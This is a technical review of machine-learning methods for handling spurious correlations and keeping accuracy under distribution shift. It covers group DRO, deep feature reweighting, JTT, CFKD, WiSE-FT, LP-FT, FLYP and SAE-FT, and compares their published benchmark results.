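Several remedies raise worst-group accuracy substantially when someone has identified the spurious feature and labelled examples for it. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) has the best record. It needs these labels only for a small balanced set, and other researchers have reproduced its main result. The evidence is much weaker when exceptions to the spurious correlation are very rare, or when nobody knows what the spurious feature is.

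### Training with group labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper, uses group labels, such as "waterbird on land", to minimise the worst-group loss instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a share $q_g$ of the attention. At each step it measures the group losses $L_g$, updates the shares by

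$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\,e^{\eta L_{g'}}},$$

and then changes the model to lower $\sum_g q_g L_g$. Suppose the step size $\eta$ is 0.01, and the loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for the other three groups. If the losses stayed there for 100 steps, the share of waterbirds on land would rise from 25% to 70%. In practice their loss falls as they get more attention, and the shares shift again.

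This objective can also fail when a network memorises the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong weight decay or early stopping. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. On Waterbirds this term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, so training gives more weight to the smallest group.

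A simpler remedy is group balancing, in which the developer discards examples from the larger groups before standard training, as Sagawa and colleagues did on CelebA. On Waterbirds this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images.

### Retraining only the last layer

DFR, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, needs no group labels for the main training set. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the whole network by standard training.
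2. Freeze every layer but the last. Take held-out examples with group labels and discard some at random until the groups are equal in size.
3. Train a new last layer on the features of these examples, using logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
4. Do this for ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

The earlier example with two cues shows why a new last layer can be enough. In balanced data the background matches the bird only half the time, so its best weight falls from 2.94 to $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, while the bird's weight stays at 2.20. The new classifier therefore uses only the bird, so it corrects most of the mismatched images but loses some accuracy on data with the same mixture as the training set.

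The balanced examples should be ones the network was not trained on. If it has memorised its training images, their features already separate the classes, so the new layer can classify them without relying on the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data worked less well.

### Guessing the groups

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues published in 2021, uses a first model's mistakes in place of group labels for the training set:

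1. Train a model by standard training, usually for a short time.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model in which those examples count several times as much as the rest.

In the two-cue example, a first model that follows the background gets exactly the 5% of mismatched images wrong. Counting each of those images 19 times gives matched and mismatched birds equal total weight, so the background no longer predicts the answer. In practice, the first model's errors identify the mismatched images less reliably. A model that has memorised the training data makes no errors on it, one that has barely learned makes errors on all kinds of images, and mislabelled images can also be among the errors.

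Later methods find or use the exceptions differently. Correct-N-Contrast (CnC) also starts from a first model's mistakes, but trains the second model to give similar features to examples that share an answer but seem to come from different groups. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses a held-out set with group labels to infer group labels for the training set. Automatic Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on withheld training examples, and gives more weight to those with a high loss.

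JTT and CnC don't train on group labels, but their published versions still rely on them for tuning. Both methods require choosing when to stop training the first model and how heavily to weight its mistakes, and researchers made these choices using worst-group accuracy on held-out data with group labels. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, virtually all methods in this field are tuned this way. They argue that a developer who has such labels should also train on them.

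### Scores on four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, for a ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on the text datasets:

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA (blond hair) | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | Held-out set, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
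| CnC | Held-out set, for tuning | 88.5% | 88.8% | – | 68.9% |
| SSA | Held-out set, for training and tuning | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| DFR | Held-out set, for training and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group balancing | Training and held-out sets | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and held-out sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Every method beats standard training by a wide margin on the image datasets. The ranking of the best methods means little, since sampling error alone is about 1.2 points for the worst group on Waterbirds. On MNLI, group balancing gains only 3 points while group DRO gains 12, probably because balancing discards examples that a language task needs. On CivilComments, even the best method misclassifies about 30% of the worst group.

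The gains can come with lower average accuracy. With DFR, average accuracy falls from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments, but by less than one percentage point on MNLI.

### Core features that standard training learns but underweights

DFR does not change the features, so its success shows that they already contained the information it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this directly by evaluating fine-tuned models on the Waterbirds test birds against a plain grey background.

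| Training images | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A model trained without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds could still recognise birds almost as well as one trained on images without backgrounds. Its errors came mostly from the weight its last layer gave to the background.

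Some of the success is due to pretraining. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) cites an earlier finding that training only a new last layer on ImageNet features gives about 88% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Results on Waterbirds alone therefore cannot show that standard training learns core features.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on Shah and colleagues' stacked images, in which a simple digit sits above a second picture that holds the core feature. When the digit always matched the answer, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the core feature if the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. If it was a car or truck, the new layer could recover the feature well only when the digit did not match the answer in at least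 1% of the training images. The total failure that Shah and colleagues reported was therefore real, but it required a perfect shortcut and a much harder core feature.

Retraining only the last layer also fails to make some features dominant. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture, and a ResNet-50 classified images that combine one object's shape with another's texture by shape only 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures without their usual texture raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76% to 65% with the retrained last layer and to 60% with the fully trained network.

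### Where last-layer retraining falls short

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced DFR's Waterbirds result almost exactly, with 92.6% accuracy on waterbirds on land. They then tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but no malignant lesion did, so they pasted patches into some malignant images in the validation and test sets to create the missing group.

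| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 86%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy after standard training. After DFR, accuracy is lowest on benign lesions without a patch, so by the usual definition worst-group accuracy rose from 64% to 78%.

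The retrained model also classifies both types of lesion much more accurately when a patch is present, which should not happen if it ignores patches. Le and colleagues found a possible cause. Some of the features that DFR kept respond to the lesion when there is no patch but to the patch when there is one, and retraining the last layer cannot separate the two responses. They acknowledge that the heatmaps they used to analyze the features are imperfect evidence. The pasted patches may also look different from real ones, in which case DFR's balanced data would contain a new shortcut.

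Another possible weakness is that a network may discard useful information before its last layer. Hameed and colleagues tested this by using balanced data to choose features from all layers, then training a classifier on them. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with DFR on CelebA (88.6% versus 86.0%) and on HAM10000, another skin-lesion dataset (69.7% versus 67.3%), but lower on Waterbirds (90.9% versus 92.8%). The gain on HAM10000 is no larger than the spread between runs. Most of the chosen features came from late layers, so early loss of information seems to be a minor problem on these datasets.

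### The 2026 reproducibility study

The benchmarks above have dozens to thousands of examples in their rarest groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods with far fewer. They used five image tasks:

- whether a small square is bright or dark, with the background's brightness as the spurious feature
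- whether a person is smiling, with the strength of a watermark
- whether a person is blond, with gender
- whether tissue contains a tumour, with the colour tint of one hospital's images
- whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow, with its size

Each of the first four tasks came in two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation images. The rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle data had one version, with its natural correlation, making nine in total.

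Besides DFR and group DRO, the study covered three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in a network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it. RR-ClArC instead fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how strongly its answer responds to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the correct answer has not changed, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

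Averaging the published scores over the nine versions gives this comparison:

| Method | Mean accuracy of the four groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest mean group accuracy in six of the nine versions. It failed on one version of the tumour task, where mean group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason, partly because judging the altered tissue images takes expert knowledge.

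The comparison favours CFKD in two ways. CFKD's teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a model trained on balanced data that the other methods did not have, and it evaluated four altered pictures for every original. Bender also co-invented CFKD, so the comparison is not an independent replication.

DFR, by contrast, had no held-out data. In eight of the nine versions, it retrained the last layer on 32 training images, most or all of which the network already classified correctly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. On the follicle task, it had 93 images per group and raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of the five methods. The study shows how the methods behave when exceptions are extremely rare, but it provides less evidence about fine-tuned models with good pretrained features because it trained every network from random weights.

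Settings were hard to choose for all the methods that relied on group labels. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image moves the mean of the four groups by 12.5 points. Delzer and Bender found that the model with the best validation score was often a poor one. This hurt P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most, because they have many settings to try and so more chances to get both images right by luck. CFKD avoided group labels here too, because it chose its stopping point by how often the teacher agreed with the network.

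Delzer and Bender also repeated the tests with group labels inferred with SpRAy, which clusters images by heatmaps of the regions that influenced the network's answer. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and they usually had to draw the clusters by hand, already knowing which feature they were looking for. In one version of the smiling task, SpRAy put 30 images in a rare group, but only six belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's mean group accuracy on follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

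Some of the variation was due to chance. On one version of the squares task, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true labels, even though the two sets were almost identical. A seven-point gap between two methods on a single dataset in this study may therefore be chance too.

### Steering attention and altering images

Developers may not need to identify the spurious feature if they can assume that it lies outside the object they want to classify. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) introduces a method that trains a model to base its answers on recognisable parts of the object. A language model lists parts for each class, such as wings and a long beak for a bird, and a segmentation model marks them in each image. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for relying on the marked regions and penalises it for relying on others. An additional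 loss term keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before fine-tuning.

The method needs no group labels or hand-drawn masks, and fine-tuning used 1,500 images from half of ImageNet's classes. Averaged over four models, accuracy on those classes rose by 7.3 points on ImageNet-A and 6.1 on ObjectNet. Accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning rose by 8.0 and 6.5 points, so the models had learned something more general than where to look for particular objects. Gains were smaller on drawings and other renditions, which have less background to ignore. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly.

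Marking individual parts may matter less than the method's name suggests. When Elisha and colleagues marked whole objects instead, one model gained 8.0 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 10.0 for parts. That gap is about as large as the difference in the model's scores with parts between experiments in the paper. They did not report worst-group accuracy, so it is unknown how well the method works when a background points to the wrong answer.

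A² (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) crops the image before classifying it. The paper found that small vision models trained without labels locate the main object better than large ones. In the DINOv3 family, 77% of the smallest model's attention fell inside the bird's bounding box on Waterbirds, compared with 58% for the largest. A² therefore uses a small model to choose two crops and a large one to turn them into features, then trains only a linear classifier. It needs no group labels and doesn't change the pretrained models.

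The table compares worst-group accuracy for one large model, DINOv2 ViT-G, except on the animals test, where it shows worst-class accuracy. Spawrious consists of generated pictures of dogs on misleading backgrounds.

| Method | Waterbirds | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many | Cats and dogs | Eight animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing, whole image | 92.8% | 77.7% | 52.4% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
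| A² | 95.3% | 79.9% | 64.6% | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| DFR, with group labels | 96.4% | 89.9% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

A² improves on plain linear probing in three of the five tests and is five points worse in another. DFR does better than A² in four of the five, so the labels are still useful when they exist. Adding A²'s crops to DFR improved worst-group accuracy in all five tests with the smallest DINOv2 model. A² fails on CelebA, where the task can concern a detail such as hair while the model's attention is elsewhere.

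Plain linear probing of this large model matches the 92.9% that DFR achieved on Waterbirds with an older ResNet-50. A stronger pretrained model can therefore raise accuracy on this benchmark as much as a remedy for spurious correlations can, so new methods need harder tests.

Generative randomisation replaces the background instead of removing it. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out the object in each training image and used an image generator to create four new backgrounds around it. They trained a ResNet-50 to produce similar features for the same object on different backgrounds, then fine-tuned it with group DRO, which requires group labels.

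Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on Waterbirds and, on two other datasets with shifting backgrounds, 81.7% (MetaShift) and 87.4% (NICO++). Yadav and colleagues list DFR scores of 92.3%, 72.8% and 87.3%, so only MetaShift shows a clear gain. Adding the generated images without the training on similar features gave 89.6% on Waterbirds, below the 91.6% they list for ordinary group DRO, so new backgrounds alone were apparently not enough.

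### Which family to trust

The families differ most in whether anyone else has confirmed their results and in what a developer has to know beforehand.

| Family | Independent evidence | Labels it needs | If the spurious feature is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO and balancing | Group DRO improved the worst group in 8 of Delzer and Bender's 9 versions | A group label for every training example | Does not apply |
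| DFR | Le and Hameed and their colleagues reproduced the Waterbirds result; weak with 8 images per group | Group labels for a small held-out set | Does not apply |
| JTT and CnC | Delzer and Bender did not test them | Group labels for tuning | Can train, but has no reliable way to choose settings |
| Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning and A² | Original papers only | No group labels | Can help if the feature lies outside the object |
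| Generative randomisation | Original paper only | Group labels, including for generated images | Needs at least the assumption that the background is to blame |

If a developer suspects a particular shortcut, the best-supported course is to label a held-out set by group and use DFR. If the shortcut is unknown, it makes sense to look for candidates first, for example by auditing the dataset, because DFR needs group labels and the same labels let the developer check whether any remedy has worked. In the meantime, A² takes few enough resources to be worth trying on tasks about the main object in a picture.

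### Unfamiliar shortcuts in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer open-ended questions, so no list of groups could cover every shortcut they might take. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead built a benchmark from actual mistakes. They started with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of those cases, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases where the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more.

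In one pattern, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. Each pattern has one real image and ten generated ones. On the real images, none of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The scores are low partly because the questions were selected from those GPT-4o had got wrong, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But scores below chance suggest that the cues drew models to particular wrong answers.

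Warning the model about misleading features helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and then ignore them, its accuracy on the real images rose from 16% to 42%. Asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy only to 25%.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on some of the patterns and tested it on others. Training on real images raised its accuracy on unseen patterns from 35.2% to 45.6%. Training on the generated images, which were ten times as numerous, raised it to 78.4%. The test covered only about 25 patterns, so the exact figure is uncertain, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a 43-point gain. But overall performance fell by 14%.

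Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and that some of its ordinary accuracy had depended on shortcuts. It could instead have learned to avoid whichever answer looked most natural, because the obvious cue pointed to a wrong answer in every generated training image. That habit would also carry over to new patterns and cause errors on ordinary questions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the model on images where the same kinds of cue point to the right answer.

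## Which fine-tuning methods preserve accuracy under distribution shift?

Several methods keep most of full fine-tuning's in-distribution accuracy gains and avoid most of its losses on shifted images. For CLIP, two of the simplest methods work about as well as the newest: averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and penalising changes to the image features. The evidence is weaker for tasks on which the model does badly before fine-tuning.

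### Fitting the head first

LP-FT (linear probing, then full fine-tuning) follows directly from the theory of feature distortion. Kumar and colleagues first train a head on the frozen features, then fine-tune the whole model starting from that head.

In their linear model, the gradient for the features is proportional to the prediction errors. A random head makes large errors, so the features change a lot while the head is still learning. They change less when fine-tuning starts from a fitted head, because its errors are small. In the earlier example with two inputs, full fine-tuning from a fitted head changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that the out-of-distribution loss stays at zero throughout LP-FT when the pretrained features are perfect, but they have no such proof for imperfect features.

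Real networks behave similarly. On the Living-17 animal photographs, LP-FT moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0011, compared with 0.0188 for full fine-tuning. These are the average accuracies over Kumar and colleagues' ten shifts:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
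| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

LP-FT gains about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution over full fine-tuning. The comparison is fair in that both methods used similar computing power and Kumar and colleagues chose the settings on in-distribution data. But a quarter of the 10 points comes from DomainNet, where full fine-tuning did unusually badly, and the out-of-distribution gain over linear probing is only 2.7 points.

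LP-FT's gain is also smaller for CLIP. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet and found that LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by 2.3 points on shifted images. CLIP's captions already provide a reasonable head, so fitting one first helps less. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments with small fine-tuning sets, LP-FT barely helped.

### Averaging the weights

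WiSE-FT, from Wortsman and colleagues, leaves fine-tuning as it is and changes the model afterwards. If $\theta_0$ are the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ the weights after fine-tuning, the final model uses

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than the original, and trying another $\alpha$ takes no further training. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and the average over the same five shifted sets as in the earlier comparison of CLIP's losses.

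| $\alpha$ | Large CLIP, ImageNet | Large CLIP, shifted | Small CLIP, ImageNet | Small CLIP, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 63.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% | 82.6% | 59.8% |
| 1 (full fine-tuning) | 86.2% | 68.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, both averaged models beat full fine-tuning on ImageNet, and on the shifted sets each beats both of the models it was averaged from. For ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, averaging raised accuracy under distribution shift from 75.0% to 78.4% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 88.2% to 86.3%.

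On six other shifts, the averaged model with $\alpha = 0.5$ scored between 1.7 and 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model and lost at most 0.3 points in-distribution. The largest gain was on YTBB-Robust, which tests whether a model stays correct across neighbouring video frames. The averaged model scored 89.7% there, below the zero-shot model's 95.8%, so most of that gain came from recovering some of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

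Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the whole straight line between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, which was fine-tuned from it. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts gives a model no better than an untrained one. Earlier work had found that accuracy also stays high between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, a property called linear mode connectivity. One conjecture is that fine-tuning stays inside a single basin of low loss, and points between the two models lie nearer its centre.

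If the outputs also change almost linearly along this line, averaging weights is close to averaging outputs:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx (1-\alpha)\,f(x;\theta_0) + \alpha\,f(x;\theta_1).$$

When only the head is fine-tuned, averaging the two models' weights is exactly the same as averaging their outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that this helps because the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. For example, if the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a dog 6 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", and the fine-tuned model scores it 4 and 5, the averages are 5 and 4. The combined prediction is therefore "dog", matching the more confident model, which is correct. For full fine-tuning, they describe the shape of the loss and its connection to accuracy under distribution shift as open problems.

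Model soups, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, average the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different hyperparameters. The greedy version adds a model only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. Soups don't need a zero-shot model, but they require several fine-tuning runs.

### Keeping the pretraining objective

FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), which Sachin Goyal and colleagues published in 2023, continues CLIP's original training instead of adding a separate head. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and trains the model to pull each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. This updates both the image and text parts of the model. At test time, the captions serve as the classifier, as they do in the zero-shot model.

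### Penalising change

Another option is to add a penalty to the loss for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty can apply to the weights or to the features $r$ that the model computes for each training image:

$$\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda\,\|r_{\text{ft}}-r_0\|^2.$$

Penalising a model's weights and penalising changes in its outputs have quite different effects during fine-tuning. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues pretrained a small model to recognise grey digits, then fine-tuned it on a task where colour was an easy shortcut. Its accuracy on the original digits fell from 96.8% to 59.0%. A penalty on the weights reduced the drop to about 14 points, and a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs reduced it to about 2. A plain penalty on the weights treats them all alike, even though some can change a great deal without affecting the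 features, while small changes to others do a lot of damage.

For a linear image model $W$ with fixed captions, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues derive what a penalty on the features does. Let $P$ project onto the directions present in the fine-tuning data, and let $W_\star$ be the smallest weights that fit the task. Full fine-tuning ends at $W_0(I-P) + W_\star$. With the penalty, training ends at

$$W_0\Big(I-\frac{1}{1+\lambda}P\Big)+\frac{1}{1+\lambda}W_\star.$$

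Averaging $W_0$ with the fully fine-tuned weights gives $W_0(I-\alpha P)+\alpha W_\star$, so in this model the penalty and WiSE-FT produce the same weights when $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$. This equivalence is not guaranteed for deep networks, but it is a reason to expect similar results from the two methods.

A fixed penalty also keeps the model from fitting the new task fully. Some methods therefore pull the model towards a running average of its own recent weights, but the pull weakens as that average approaches the current weights. TRACER instead uses an average of all versions of the model since the start of fine-tuning, in which the earliest and latest count more. It takes about 38% longer per epoch than full fine-tuning.

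SAE-FT restricts which features may change. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, proceed as follows:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the zero-shot model's features. For the small CLIP model, it approximates each image's features with 16 directions from a dictionary of 2,048. Many directions correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a ladder.
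2. During fine-tuning, they compute the features and active directions of each image in both the original and the current model.
3. They penalise any change in the features that the dictionary cannot express, and any direction that is active now but was inactive before.

With $\Delta r$ for the change in the features, $\Delta s$ for the change in the activations, $D$ for the dictionary and $p$ for its size, the penalty is

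$$\lambda_1\,\|\Delta r - D\,\Delta s\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}|s_k^{\text{ft}}|.$$

Since 16 directions must always be active, the model mostly has to reweight the ones it already used. For one picture of a pirate ship, the "schooner" direction was strongest before fine-tuning and the "pirate ship" direction was strongest afterwards. On average, 78% of the active directions stayed active after SAE-FT, compared with 67% under the plain penalty on the features, 43% under WiSE-FT and 19% under full fine-tuning.

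### One model, four shifted test sets

Both 2026 papers report results for the small CLIP model (ViT-B/16) after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The scores under distribution shift are averages over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Model Stock is a later method, related to model soups, that also mixes in the pretrained weights.

| Method | ImageNet, Morelli and colleagues | Shifted, same source | ImageNet, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | Shifted, same source |
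|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| LP-FT | – | – | 82.1% | 59.4% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% | 82.7% | 60.6% |
| Penalty on weights | – | – | 82.9% | 57.3% |
| Model Stock | – | – | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 81.7% | 64.4% | – | – |
| Penalty on features | 82.8% | 64.5% | – | – |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | – | – |
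| TRACER | 82.8% | 65.5% | – | – |

SAE-FT beats the plain penalty on features by 0.1 points, which is no larger than the variation between its own runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal and say the method's main advantage is control over which features change. The penalty on weights had almost no effect here, perhaps because it was too weak.

Differences of a point or two between papers mean little, because even the baseline varies. Full fine-tuning of this model averages 59.1% and 57.1% in the table, and 54.9% in Wortsman and colleagues' results. Morelli and colleagues copied most scores for competing methods from earlier papers, so WiSE-FT's advantage over full fine-tuning is 5.3 points in their table but 9.5 points in the original experiment. WiSE-FT's score also varies, averaging 61.9% in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), close to what Wortsman and colleagues measured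 at $\alpha = 0.7$.

### Training on several domains

The methods so far are designed to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Domain generalisation instead trains on data from several sources, called domains, to find patterns that hold in all of them. A model might train on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then be tested on sketches. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final layer is best in every domain. CORAL matches the features' means and covariances across domains.

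*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for comparing such algorithms under equal conditions. The study ran nine algorithms on seven datasets, with 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy on the unseen domain for four of the algorithms.

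| Algorithm | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% |

No algorithm beat standard training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Their version of standard training also beat the best published results on four datasets, including 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, which mixes photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They credit a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning. Earlier papers had apparently compared new algorithms with a weak baseline.

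IRM clearly outperformed standard training only on coloured digits, where colour is a misleading cue. It scored 70.2% against 58.5% with settings chosen on the test domain, but both methods scored about 52% with settings chosen on the training domains.

Later work here has also shifted towards preserving pretraining. Some methods average the weights during training, and one, MIRO, keeps the fine-tuned features informative about the pretrained ones. But *ERM++* (2023) reports that standard training with still more tuning outperformed all the recent methods on DomainBed, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's warning about weak baselines still applies.

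### Choosing settings without shifted data

Developers usually have no labelled data from the shift that will occur, and in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide for choosing these settings. For the small CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy peaks when $\alpha$ is between 0.65 and 0.75, where accuracy on shifted data is 2 to 4 points below its own peak at 0.4. The default of 0.5 loses only half a point, but Wortsman and colleagues recommended it after seeing results on shifted data.

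Morelli and colleagues don't state which data they used to choose the strength of SAE-FT's penalty. The weakest value they list gave the best ImageNet accuracy, but they used a stronger one. This hardly matters, since accuracy under distribution shift varied by only 0.4 points across the range. The dictionary matters more, since four other combinations of dictionary size and number of active directions lowered accuracy under shift by 2 to 4 points. All four did worse than the plain penalty on features, although Morelli and colleagues did not retune SAE-FT's penalty for each one.

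### Beyond ImageNet and strong zero-shot models

Most of these tests use variants of ImageNet, on which CLIP is already good before fine-tuning, so a method can easily score well by staying close to the original model. With the small CLIP model, WiSE-FT beat full fine-tuning by 15.5 points on ImageNet-A and 13.1 on ImageNet-R, where fine-tuning had hurt accuracy most, but by only 1.9 on ImageNet-V2. Newer work still relies on the same test sets. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of 0.9 points over the previous best method, which is smaller than the differences between the baseline scores reported in different papers.

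Two WILDS datasets, iWildCam and FMoW, are a harder test because zero-shot CLIP does badly on them. Morelli and colleagues report these scores for the small model. The iWildCam score is macro F1, which penalizes both missed animals and false alarms and counts every species equally. The FMoW score is accuracy, which for the shifted data is measured in the region where the model does worst.

| Method | iWildCam, in-distribution | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, in-distribution | FMoW, later years |
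|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| WiSE-FT, best $\alpha$ | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| Penalty on features | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

The advantages shrink to a few points. SAE-FT has the best score on new cameras, but its runs varied by 1.6 points, about as much as its lead over FLYP. The default $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives too much weight to a zero-shot model that performs poorly on the task. The best values were 0.8 for iWildCam and 0.9 for FMoW.

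The table's two iWildCam rows must come from different fine-tuning runs, because they show WiSE-FT with the best $\alpha$ scoring below the fine-tuned model. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives back the fine-tuned model, so the best $\alpha$ can never do worse. Wortsman and colleagues compared WiSE-FT with the same fine-tuned model it started from, using the large CLIP model, and found that $\alpha = 0.5$ raised the score on new cameras from 39.9 to 46.1, even though the zero-shot model scored only 15.5. A weak zero-shot model therefore doesn't rule out averaging, but it makes the default $\alpha$ unreliable, and a few hundred labelled images from the new location would be a better basis for choosing it.

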